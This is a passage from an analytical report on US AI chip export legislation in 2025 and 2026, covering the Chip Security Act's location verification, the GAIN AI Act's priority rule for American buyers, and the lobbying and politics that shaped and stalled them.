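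The change may also have come from the large American cloud companies. They would benefit most from certifying their own data centers, and the control requirement fits their business well. But neither Microsoft nor Amazon requested this wording in a public letter, and a committee lawyer could have written it to avoid requiring a network connection at secure sites.

Audits could be a weak substitute. Rehman, a blogger who has no legal training and supports a pause in AI development, objected in November 2026 that the bill required only "periodic" inspections. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can hide evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits without warning. A successful inspection also does not show where the chips will be a month later, as in Foster's story about the Singapore data center that was empty when inspectors returned. Commerce could solve much of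 this by requiring surprise visits, which nothing in the text prevents.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require ten more full-time employees at BIS, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031. They would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not list site visits as part of their work, so the companies would probably have to arrange and pay for most audits.

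The hawks tolerated these alternatives even though the Select Committee on China had originally asked for verification on the chip itself. At the March markup, Moolenaar still described the bill as "implementing location verification". FDD Action had urged members to vote for it the day before, saying it would require "technical security measures to detect and prevent" smuggling. Huizenga's office used the same phrase when it announced the vote. The two had probably shared talking points, which suggests that FDD Action was in closer contact with the sponsor than its public endorsement would show. Neither description mentioned that a company might be able to comply by having someone count its chips.

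Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia makes the concession look less necessary on technical grounds, even though Newsroom America described the signal-based check as the toughest of the bill's options. The bill no longer guarantees that any chip will report its location, though Commerce can still require location signals from companies or regions where it considers smuggling most likely.

### The argument over new security holes

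Critics warned that the bill could make American chips easier to attack. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, location verification could compromise the systems that depend on the chips, including those of allied countries. The concern is reasonable because software that answers messages from outside a data center gives attackers another target, and a flaw in it could affect a very large number of machines at once.

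Some critics compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read private communications. The US government promoted the device in the 1990s but abandoned it after security experts and privacy advocates objected. The Action Fund replied that the comparison was wrong because location verification needs no new hardware and does not give anyone access to the data a chip is processing. The chip's owner would control the software, which would run separately from AI training and locate a chip only to within about 50 miles.

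The Action Fund also pointed out that Nvidia's chips can already prove their configuration remotely and securely. Companies use this feature for cloud services that handle confidential data, and a location check could use the same channel. Data-center operators also monitor each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about its owner's work than a rough location would.

That is a good reply to the claim that the bill would create a Clipper Chip, but a less convincing one to the general warning about vulnerabilities. The Action Fund said that a software update would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities", but attackers routinely exploit software flaws. The original bill required Commerce to analyze whether further security features could create new vulnerabilities, so the sponsors took the possibility seriously from the start.

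The Action Fund was also too reassuring about government access. It said that companies would keep the location data unless they had evidence of diversion or tampering to report. But all the published texts since May 2025 would let Commerce verify where exported chips were and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Commerce might never build a live feed, and it would not see what a chip was computing, but a worldwide register of American AI chips seems to be more than the Action Fund's readers would have expected.

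The sponsors changed the text partly in the critics' favor. The July 2025 draft added that the Act did not direct Commerce to require anything that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity. It also excluded any mandate for a "hardware-based" location check. The term was awkward because the proposed software check relies on a secret key stored in the chip's hardware.

The June 2026 amendment fixed this problem by excluding only mechanisms that need "physical changes to hardware". A software update that uses an existing key would now clearly qualify. The amendment also changed "undermine" in the earlier drafts to "meaningfully undermine", so a small theoretical risk would not rule out a method. These changes fit the researchers' design and help anyone who wants location signals, but the sponsors have not said who proposed them.

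### What remained for overseeing AI development

The May 2025 bills required Commerce to study workload verification, meaning methods of checking what chips are computing, and to require those methods on exported chips if it found them appropriate. For someone concerned about dangerous AI, the study would have been the most valuable provision, because limits on training are hard to enforce without such checks. The August amendment dropped the study, and the June 2026 amendment did not restore it.

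No letter or public comment objected specifically to the words "workload verification methods." The closest objection was Nvidia's complaint about spyware, since a tool that checks what a chip is computing could also reveal a customer's secrets. By December 2025 the Action Fund was presenting the bill's narrower scope as a strength, writing that it "verifies where chips are, not what they compute." If safety advocates had put the original phrase in the bill, they were not publicly defending it by then.

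The amended bill requires more studies, but their scope is narrower. The June 2026 amendment requires an initial assessment of security mechanisms, a later assessment of improvements with three annual updates, and yearly reviews of foreign competitors' chips. It also requires the Defense Department to report every year on how China's Rocket Force uses AI. This report serves the hawks' interest in the Chinese military and has little to do with finding smuggled chips.

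The purposes of the main study also changed. Under the 2025 text, Commerce could look for features that served "any national security or foreign policy objective" it considered appropriate, which might have covered an international agreement on AI. The June 2026 list omits this purpose and adds technology leadership, orderly implementation and industry feedback. Officials may still examine other ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. That could perhaps include workload checks, but officials would not have to study them.

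The original bill gave Commerce one year to finish its assessment and two more to require any features it found appropriate. Under both 2026 versions, Commerce has two years for the assessment and "may" require new features within the following two, so even a favorable assessment would no longer lead automatically to a requirement. Rehman calculated from these deadlines that improvements might take about four years to arrive. Rehman also blamed the longer deadlines on pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which was an assumption, although it fits the industry's public position.

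The register of exported chips is the most useful provision for AI oversight that survived. Researchers had suggested a central register by 2023, and Rehman wanted it to be mandatory because it could help verify a future treaty. It has been optional since the first bill, but Commerce's power to collect the information has expanded from license holders to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. The information would be as useful for investigating smuggling as for negotiating a treaty.

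The register would still miss chips in the United States. The original bill covered only exports, and the June 2026 amendment explicitly rules out applying the Act's requirements to chips inside the country. The Action Fund estimated that the United States held most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a regulator using the register to look for dangerous training runs could not see much of the relevant hardware.

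## Who shaped the rule giving American buyers priority

Safety researchers contributed less to the GAIN AI Act than to the Chip Security Act. Several think tank papers described the Chip Security Act's location verification before any sponsor proposed it, but no paper or memo has turned up that proposed giving American customers priority for AI chips before the GAIN AI Act did. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren had put the idea into an amendment by September 2, 2025, about seven weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. Safety groups backed it once the text was public. Amazon and Microsoft were backing it by mid-November, by which time it included an exemption that would help them abroad.

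### How the priority rule would work

A right of first refusal lets its holder buy something on the terms a seller has agreed with someone else. If a landlord finds a buyer willing to pay $300,000 for a house, a tenant with this right can buy it at that price. The GAIN AI Act would give a similar right to American people, companies and universities whenever a chip seller wanted to supply China or certain other countries.

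The first Senate text, amendment SA 3714, printed in the Congressional Record, covers chips that exceed certain thresholds for computing power or for how fast they exchange data with memory or other chips. The memory threshold matters most for the H20. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under earlier limits on computing power, but it exchanges about 4,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, above the amendment's threshold of 1,400.

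The priority rule applies to sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China. It also applies to any country that the Director of National Intelligence believes is hosting, or intends to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence base. The rule might have covered Djibouti, where China has a naval base.

A sale to one of these countries would go through five steps:

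1. The seller publishes a notice that it intends to make the sale, with the price and quantity. Commerce would set up a website for this.
2. American buyers get at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips at that price.
3. The seller gives those buyers preference over the foreign customer.
4. The seller certifies in its license application that it has done so. It must also certify that it has no backlog of American requests for the same or comparable chips, that it does not foresee the export causing one or reducing production for Americans, and that it is not offering foreigners better terms.
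5. BIS must refuse the license if the certification is missing. If the seller provides it, BIS can still refuse the license for other reasons.

Suppose a Chinese company orders 10,000 chips at $10,000 each. Within the 15 days, an American cloud company asks for 4,000 of them, a startup for 1,500 and a university for 500. The seller has to offer those 6,000 chips to the Americans first, and if they buy, it earns the same $60 million the Chinese company would have paid for them. It can then apply for a license to export the other 4,000.

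Whether the seller gets the license depends largely on its backlog. If another American customer is still waiting for even 50 comparable chips, the seller cannot truthfully certify that it has no backlog, and BIS must block all 4,000. The right of first refusal would delay the sale by about three weeks and shrink it, but the backlog test could stop it. For a company with more orders than it can fill, that is close to an export ban. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) likewise described the effect on Nvidia and its rival AMD as a bar on such sales.

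### From the Senate amendment to the November bill

Senators never voted on SA 3714 by itself. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, included the text in his manager's amendment, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate adopted that amendment, a substitute for the whole defense bill, by unanimous consent on October 9, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 3748 to Senate Bill 2296* (2025). The 77 to 20 vote reported in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) was on the entire defense bill, so it does not show how many senators wanted priority for American buyers. Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*, a law firm's summary of the provision that passed, lists the same main certifications as SA 3714.

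Moolenaar offered nearly identical text for the House defense bill. The file published by the U.S. Congress has drafting stamps from August 28 and September 2, so the House and Senate sponsors were probably working together before the idea became public. Moolenaar's version covered more kinds of chips and specified that the new rule would not weaken any other license requirement.

Banks introduced the separate Senate bill, S. 3150, on November 6. Its text differs from SA 3714 in ways that mattered a great deal to particular companies.

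| | SA 3714, September 2025 | S. 3150, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips covered | Any chip above the thresholds | A broader technical list, but only chips designed or marketed for data centers |
| Exports that need a license under the Act | Those to all countries except certain groups of mostly friendly ones | Those to buyers in countries of concern, or to companies whose parent is based in one |
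| Public notice | Includes price and quantity | Need not reveal prices, contract terms, delivery schedules or customers |
| What American buyers must do | Ask to buy within the notice period | Ask to buy, then take real steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days |
| Backlog | Not defined | Documented requests that the seller cannot fill within normal delivery times |
| Competing American buyers | Commerce sets procedures, which must allow small orders to be combined | Officials may not choose one American buyer over another |
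| American companies' chips abroad | No exemption | No license under two existing rules for chips that a "trusted" company owns and controls outside countries of concern |

Chip companies got much of what they asked for. John Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned in *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* on September 5 that any American could delay an export indefinitely just by expressing interest. He also objected that ordinary production times might count as a backlog, that sellers would have to publish confidential prices, and that the rule would cover gaming chips and extend controls to more than 140 new countries. The November bill at least partly addressed each complaint. In the example above, if the cloud company asked for 4,000 chips but never completed the purchase, the seller could apply to export 8,000 instead of 4,000.

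In December, Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) still listed the association and Nvidia as opponents, despite these changes. The bill kept the backlog test, the provision most likely to reduce their sales.

The changes between September and November may have hurt small buyers. The September text required Commerce to let them combine their orders, so that a group of universities could match a large Chinese purchase. The November bill would still give preference to an American who wanted only some of the chips, but it dropped the website and the requirement that Commerce let buyers combine orders. If Americans asked for 12,000 of the 10,000 chips, the seller would decide who went without, and it could favor a cloud company that buys from it every year.

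The China hawks lost one provision in the November bill and gained another. The bill dropped the September text's nonbinding statement that the United States should deny export licenses for the most powerful AI chips, but it applied the priority rule to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Under SA 3714, a sale to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would have needed a license but no certification that American buyers came first.

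### The H20 decision and the search for an earlier source

The timing is consistent with Banks and Warren responding to the H20 decision. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill on July 9 and sent it to the full Senate on July 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Wicker's September 4 substitute added provisions to that bill. The GAIN AI Act was one of them, since Neuffer complained that it had bypassed committee review.

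Those dates don't rule out a buyer-priority plan from the spring. The committee had finished voting by the time the administration changed its mind on the H20, and export controls fall under the Senate Banking Committee's jurisdiction. Either fact could explain why such a plan wasn't in the July bill.

The text of SA 3714 is better evidence. It states that American companies are already selling AI chips to embargoed countries while Americans wait. It calls for refusing exports of the most powerful chips outright and restricting exports of less advanced ones as long as American buyers are waiting for them. The restriction on less advanced chips makes most sense as a response to the renewed H20 sales.

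Supporters made the same connection from the start. Chris MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* announced ARI's support when the text came out and noted that the administration had reversed itself on the H20 and was considering Blackwell sales too. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* also describes the measure as an attempt to address the H20 decision. By October supporters were also worried about the B30A, which MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* described as a planned Blackwell-based chip for China, more powerful than the H20 or the H100.

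The H20 decision therefore very likely explains the amendment's timing, but not why the sponsors chose a priority rule over a simple ban. One plausible reason is that a ban would have openly overruled a Republican president, while priority for Americans used his own language. Bloomberg wrote that the "America first" framing was meant to appeal to the administration.

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argued in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* (2025) that the Act revived parts of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. He said the Diffusion Rule was partly meant to keep at least half of American companies' AI chip production for users at home. Giving Americans priority in individual sales is different from reserving a share of production for them. The November exemption is closer to the Diffusion Rule, since under it a "trusted" company could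 not put most of its chips' computing power outside the United States.

The rule has older precedents outside AI policy. The US has long restricted exports of some goods to protect supplies at home, although Neuffer called the Act an "unprecedented expansion" of the scope and intent of export controls. BIS still applies such "short supply" controls to certain western red cedar logs. Rights of first refusal are also common in property and business contracts, so a Senate lawyer could have combined the two ideas without reading a paper about AI.

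No safety group has publicly claimed to have invented the rule. The Horizon fellow hosted by Banks's office could have brought in outside advice, though this is undocumented, and an unpublished memo may exist. Still, the public record suggests that the rule came from the sponsors' offices and gives no reason to think it came from compute governance research.

### Banks, Warren and the advocacy groups

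Banks presented the rule as fairness to American customers and called it "very simple" on Bannon's podcast, according to Washington Technology. Moolenaar described the House bill in similar terms, as "an America First Chip Policy in action", in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill aims to protect America’s leadership in AI chips* (2025). With this language, the two China hawks could oppose the administration on chip sales while still sounding loyal to it.

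Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, emphasized small businesses and startups that had to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Her support helped make the measure bipartisan before any outside group had publicly endorsed it.

The best-known outside appeal was a letter to Senate leaders on September 9 from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants the government to do more for domestic industry. Brad Carson signed for ARI and Oren Cass for American Compass. The text had already been public for a week, so the letter could not have put the rule in the defense bill, though it could have helped keep it there.

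Carson and Cass based their argument mostly on supply. They wrote that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked up for about a year, and that some analysts expected a shortage of advanced packaging, the process that joins processors to their memory, to last through 2028. The H20 and the planned Chinese versions of Blackwell would use the same scarce memory and packaging as chips for Americans. They saw smuggling as further evidence that Chinese buyers were competing for the same hardware. They did not mention loss of control or any other catastrophic risk from AI.

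The letter also understated the Act's effect on exports to American allies and partners. It told senators that the Act placed "no restrictions" on these exports. That was true of the priority rule, which covered only embargoed countries and countries that hosted their bases. But SA 3714 would also have required a license for chips going to partners such as Malaysia.

Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described the GAIN AI Act to Transformer as "America First, for AI". The Action Fund had also borrowed the hawks' language for the Chip Security Act, but the GAIN AI Act had little to do with safety. The rule would have moved chips from Chinese developers to American ones without reducing the total number of chips, monitoring training runs or requiring American companies to test their models.

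Safety advocates could still have good reasons to support the Act. Those who think American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, or that a larger American lead would leave more time for caution, would want the chips to stay in the United States. But others in the movement think the American companies are the main danger, and they would see the Act as useless or worse. Nothing in either Senate text looks like a concession to their concerns. Of the two chip bills, the Act is the clearer case of safety advocates joining someone else's agenda, even though it was the one Nvidia's "doomer" campaign targeted.

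### What Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain

In the fall of 2025, few technology companies wanted to oppose Nvidia in public. Transformer reported during the Senate debate that none of the leading AI developers had made a formal public statement on the Act. ARI's MacKenzie thought they feared that Nvidia, their supplier, could "move you to the back of the line".

The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-November that Amazon had joined Microsoft in supporting the rule and that Anthropic also favored it, according to extracts in Chip Briefing's *Daily*. Microsoft had backed it publicly, while officials from Amazon's cloud business had spoken privately to Senate staff, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) noted that Meta and Google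 had taken no position.

Cloud companies' desire for more chips is the obvious explanation for the rule, but executives at Amazon and Microsoft had just played down the shortage. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* says the law would give both companies priority access. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, told investors on October 30 that "maybe the bottleneck is power", although he thought it might later become chips. A day earlier, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had said the company had been short of space or power, not processors. Brookings quoted both remarks as evidence against the bill.

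The exemption for "trusted" companies probably mattered more. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reported that the corporate supporters favored the exemption because it would ease their global operations. To qualify, a company would need approved security measures and yearly audits or attestations, and investors from countries of concern could not own more than 10 percent of it. A large American cloud company could meet those conditions far more easily than a small one building its first data center overseas.

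The exemption also reversed a position in Moolenaar's House amendment, which said that nothing in the new rule would reduce any existing license requirement. The November Senate bill waived some of those requirements for the kind of company that was then lobbying for it. No document shows that Amazon or Microsoft wrote the exemption, but it reflects their interests more clearly than anything else in the bill.

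The rule would also have hurt Amazon and Microsoft's Chinese competitors. Tencent, which runs a large cloud business, was reporting that a chip shortage was slowing its growth, according to the same issue of Chip Briefing. Amazon and Microsoft had a commercial reason to want that shortage to continue.

None of these motives fits every company. Meta buys enormous numbers of Nvidia chips and would have gained from priority, yet it took no position. Neither did Google, which runs data centers around the world and could have used the exemption. Meta may have stayed silent because it feared Nvidia. Google may have done so because it designs many of its own chips and depends less on Nvidia, but Amazon also designs chips, and it backed the bill.

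Anthropic's motives for supporting the rule are mixed, as they are on chip controls generally. It uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Transformer mentioned a suspicion that this made it more willing to annoy Nvidia. Anthropic may have supported the rule out of concern for safety, but other motives could be enough to explain its support.

Commercial interest explains Amazon's and Microsoft's support better than fear of catastrophe or of China does. It does not explain why the bill exists, because the sponsors had written the priority rule and the Senate had passed it before the corporate campaign became visible. The companies probably influenced the November rewrite.

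### Were AI chips actually scarce?

The argument for the Act depends on whether chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to Americans. Gregory Allen, who advises the AI center at CSIS, told Transformer that Nvidia has had more willing customers than chips since 2022, so any chips sold to China would "have come at the expense of customers elsewhere", especially in the United States. On this view, export controls had already been helping American buyers get chips for years.

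Allen's reasoning holds as long as production limits supply. Nvidia replied that the H20 was a different product and that selling it had "no impact" on supplies of its other chips. McGrail answered that the H20 and the better chips use the same components and factories, so Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead. McGrail has the stronger argument about future production, but selling China the H20s that Nvidia had already built would not reduce the number of Blackwells available to Americans.

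The November text reflected McGrail's position. Its backlog test covers "comparable" chips that rely on a substantially similar production process or supply, so unfilled American orders for Blackwells could block an H20 sale even if no American wanted an H20.

Nvidia's statements to investors made its position awkward. On the August 27 earnings call, as Transformer quoted him, Huang said "the buzz is" that everything is sold out, including the H100 and H200, and went on to describe startups scrambling for computing capacity. That sounds more like market gossip than a report on Nvidia's inventory, but Carson and Cass left out "the buzz is" when they used the remark in their letter.

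Nvidia later explained that Huang had been talking about cloud rentals, not chip sales. A startup can indeed struggle to rent a server while Nvidia still has chips to sell. But cloud companies that run out of capacity usually buy more chips, so the two shortages are hard to separate for long.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, suggested that waits of several months may be normal for advanced processors. The November definition of a backlog is close to this view, because it counts an order only if the seller cannot fill it within standard delivery times. If a year's wait were standard, Nvidia could have a year of unfilled American orders and still certify that it had no backlog. Brookings warned that regulators might use a shorter standard delivery time than the companies did.

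Carson and Cass argued that Nvidia's position was inconsistent, because if chips were plentiful, it could fill every American order and then export as many as it liked. This is a good answer to the claim that the Act would end sales to China, but it doesn't address the burden of complying. The seller would have to predict whether an export might cause a shortage in the next 12 months, and Brookings pointed out that a reasonable forecast can look careless afterwards. The bill also called for penalties for misrepresentation. Sellers would have had to consider their disclosures to investors, so Nvidia would have had trouble telling shareholders that its products were sold out while assuring BIS that no buyers were waiting.

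Howell denied that there was a shortage, citing Nvidia's assurance that it never deprived American customers and a July statement by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Nvidia and the administration both had a stake in the matter, since Nvidia wanted the Chinese sales and the administration had just allowed them. The evidence from Brookings is more independent but covers only Amazon and Microsoft. They are two of Nvidia's largest customers and the least likely to wait for chips, so their lack of electricity is weak evidence about whether a startup or university can buy a few hundred.

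Howell's other main objection was that the Act was protectionism rather than security policy, because it rationed less advanced chips that China could otherwise buy. The sponsors probably wouldn't have denied that they were favoring American customers. But Howell understated the existing controls, because H20 sales to China had required a license since April 2025. Howell also expected that license paperwork would slow deliveries and that lost revenue would leave American chip designers with less money for research.

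Brookings added that Chinese buyers would offer less, or go elsewhere, if an American could take over their deal at the last minute, and that foreign chipmakers would exploit the public notices. The second objection is much stronger against the September text, which required sellers to publish prices, than against the November bill, which protected price information. The first matters less if Nvidia has more customers than chips, because it could easily replace a discouraged Chinese buyer. If chips are plentiful, the Act would put off foreign customers and do little for Americans.

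Brookings lists Amazon and Microsoft as unrestricted donors, but their money evidently did not determine its position, since it published this criticism three weeks after their support for the bill became known. The Trump administration's view of supply also shifted. White House officials had asked Congress to reject the bill, but in January 2026 BIS required a no-delay certificate for H200 sales to China, which is a weaker version of the bill's backlog test.

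## Why the measures were dropped in 2025 and revived in 2026

The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate as part of the defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it in private talks two months later, after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. The Chip Security Act did not pass the Senate in 2025. It advanced in 2026 alongside two newer bills, without the GAIN AI Act's rule giving American buyers priority. Too much changed between the two attempts to isolate one cause, but the order of events makes some explanations much less likely than others.

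### How the first attempt failed

Huizenga had filed the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House's $893 billion defense bill, and Moolenaar had offered an amendment nearly identical to the Senate's GAIN AI Act. The House passed the bill on September 10, 2025, without either measure. The vote was fairly close, but *House passes $893 billion defense policy bill with war powers repeal* (Shane, 2025) reported that most Democrats opposed the bill because of fights over social issues, so the margin is weak evidence of members' views on chips. House leaders could keep a measure out without making members vote against it, because the speaker's allies run the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments reach the floor.

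The Chip Security Act wasn't ready that autumn. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had not yet voted on it, and the version Huizenga filed in late August still contained questions from its drafters. That is enough to explain why the bill did not advance, whatever Nvidia's lobbyists were doing.

The GAIN AI Act was in a stronger position because the Senate had already passed it in its defense bill. Nextgov reported in early December that two people familiar with the talks did not expect it to survive, and noted that the House bill had no matching provision. But the House bill also lacked the FIGHT China Act, a proposal by Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, to stop Americans from funding Chinese work on AI, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. That act was in the Senate bill too, and Nextgov's sources expected it to be in the final text. One of them said, "Maybe GAIN is dead, but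 there is still a chance" for the FIGHT China Act.

Therefore, neither the gap in the House bill nor a general reluctance to provoke Beijing can have been the whole problem. The two measures had different opponents. The FIGHT China Act would mainly have restricted investors, while the GAIN AI Act threatened sales that Nvidia wanted to make and that the White House was considering allowing. The comparison is rough, since the FIGHT China Act may just have had more supporters among the negotiators.

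On December 3, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). "Rejects" is a little misleading, because negotiators left the provision out of the text they were about to release, so no member had to vote against it. By December 12 the House had passed the final bill and sent it to the Senate, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

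### Who opposed the GAIN AI Act

Nvidia had to persuade people who had the power to block the measures. It argued that the Act would restrict global competition and was unnecessary, because the company would never deprive American customers of chips. On December 3, Jensen Huang told reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office in Washington that he was there to "answer questions about AI", according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a longer version of the same Bloomberg story.

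The negotiators had probably decided to drop the measure before Huang arrived on Capitol Hill. Bloomberg Law's story, published at 12:50 p.m. Washington time on the day of his visit, already described the measure as out of the bill. Bloomberg's source warned that the situation could still change, so Huang may have wanted to make sure it didn't.

At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired "dozens of lobbyists" to fight his bill, according to Faisal. Banks was questioning a witness he distrusted and did not cite a source for the number. Nvidia's lobbying disclosures could not confirm that it spent this much on the bill, because companies report their total lobbying costs each quarter and list the bills they worked on, but do not have to say how much they spent on each one. Even if Nvidia's total was $5 million, some of that would probably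 have gone to other subjects.

The figure is still more than 150 times the $30,000 that Allegiance Strategies reported receiving from the American Security Fund for one quarter of 2025, although the amounts may cover different periods and the Fund was only one of several safety groups paying lobbyists. Microsoft and Amazon also backed the GAIN AI Act by November, so Nvidia was up against large companies as well as nonprofits.

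The White House probably mattered more than Nvidia. It had asked Congress to reject the Act, and TTNews reported that David Sacks had repeatedly suggested selling more American chips to China to extend US technological leadership. Trump had said he was open to exporting a weaker Blackwell chip, but important members of his cabinet opposed this.

At the time, the White House was also deciding whether to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The GAIN AI Act's backlog test could have blocked those sales as long as Americans were waiting for comparable chips. BIS loosened the rules for the H200 the following month, so the Act would have taken away a choice the administration was about to make. Sacks and his colleagues therefore had reason to oppose it regardless of any lobbying by Nvidia.

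Darrell West's argument that Trump has to sign almost anything in a defense bill also applied in 2025, but it did not help the GAIN AI Act. A president can block a provision without a veto by objecting early enough, and negotiators removed this one before the bill reached Trump.

Johnson's role is the hardest to establish. The reporting places Huang outside his office but does not describe what the two men discussed, if they met at all. House leaders were well placed to carry the president's objections into the talks, since their bill did not contain the measure and they could refuse to accept the Senate's text. White House opposition most likely had its effect this way, but that is an inference, because negotiators settled the text in private.

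### The Super Micro case and the committee vote

TTNews reported that by the time the hawks lost, they were working on the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Act, which would write the existing limits on chip sales to China into law. This was simpler than making sellers offer chips to Americans first, and part of the 2026 package took the same approach.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors brought indictments in a smuggling case involving Super Micro, which makes servers that contain Nvidia chips. On March 26 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, and Bloomberg Government ran a headline describing the bill as advancing after the Super Micro case.

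The indictments helped the Chip Security Act much more than they could have helped the GAIN AI Act. Allegations that people diverted servers strongly support the case for location checks, but they are not evidence that American universities are waiting for chips. This is one plausible reason why the Chip Security Act came back and the GAIN AI Act's priority rule did not.

But the indictments probably did not determine the committee's decision. FDD Action was already asking committee members for their votes in the first days of March, so supporters expected the committee to act soon. The committee voted 42 to 0, and a bill with that much support would very likely have passed without a new criminal case. The sponsors had also spent the previous summer making the text easier to accept by allowing audits and company attestations. The case may have affected how quickly the committee moved, or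 how safe members felt supporting the bill.

### Why Banks moved to another bill

On April 30, 2026, Banks introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate. The version that reached the defense bill talks would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. His original cosponsors were Warren, Cotton, the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts and two more Democrats, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Warren and Cotton had also sponsored the GAIN AI Act with him.

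Banks has said little about why he switched. At the December hearing he still called the GAIN AI Act "my bill" and sounded annoyed about how it had died. At a defense forum that weekend, he urged the Senate to pass the Overwatch Act and the other chip measures. In the excerpts his office released, he did not renew the proposal to give American buyers priority.

There are at least two good explanations. One is that BIS had already put a weaker version of the backlog test into its January 2026 conditions for H200 sales. A statute would have been stronger and harder to reverse, but Banks could no longer say that nobody was protecting American customers.

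The other explanation is that the new bill was easier for the White House to accept. Banks's office said in July that the bill would put the administration's ban on exporting the most advanced chips into law for 18 months. The GAIN AI Act had threatened sales that Trump was about to allow, whereas the core of the Overwatch Act would only stop him from lifting the existing ban. The administration would find it much harder to campaign against a ban it was already enforcing, though it could still dislike the 30-day review, which would give Congress a say over chips like the H200.

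Banks seems to have learned from the defeat. He kept his goal of limiting chip sales to China but gave up a rule that had drawn many technical objections. Nothing public suggests that safety groups advised him to do this.

### The Senate package in July

Roger Wicker, who had put the GAIN AI Act into his manager's amendment in 2025, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the one for fiscal 2027. The AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act were to be included too. The MATCH Act would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and would apply American controls to their companies' machines if they refused.

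Banks and Warren had led the push to include the bills in the package, according to the news item that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted on July 15. By then, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills. The item called the package "a big win for China hawks" and did not mention safety advocates. Bloomberg had put the two groups on the same side against Nvidia in its account of the 2025 fight, so reporters did not always overlook the advocates. Their absence from the July item suggests that its reporter's sources saw the package as the hawks' work.

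The senators had to compromise to get this far. An earlier version of the Overwatch Act would have banned Blackwell sales for two years, and the package cut the ban to 18 months. The administration had not taken a public position on any of the three bills.

Then the whole defense bill stalled over issues unrelated to chips. On July 14, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate because they objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its own bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. House Republicans had arranged to attach the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, an elections bill, to the version they sent to the Senate. By September it was clear the Senate would not take up the defense bill before the November elections.

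The delay gave opponents time to organize. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government had already objected in July. In September a coalition led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the bill. The coalition argued that the act would reinforce a perception abroad that American products "cannot be trusted", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

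The coalition wrote that even the impression of more government control over American technology was harmful, whereas the industry had earlier complained about deadlines and feasibility. No redraft could have met this new objection, because any American law about tracking chips might put off foreign buyers, even one that a company could comply with by having someone count the chips. The previous year's concessions had evidently not won the industry's support. Anthropic was the notable exception among the large AI companies.

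When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Democrats Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference to press for votes on the bills. Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away export controls. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and blamed Biden for letting technology go overseas. Nothing Roll Call quoted from Desai opposed the bills, whereas a year earlier the White House had been lobbying to kill one.

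### The spy allegations and Scott's approval

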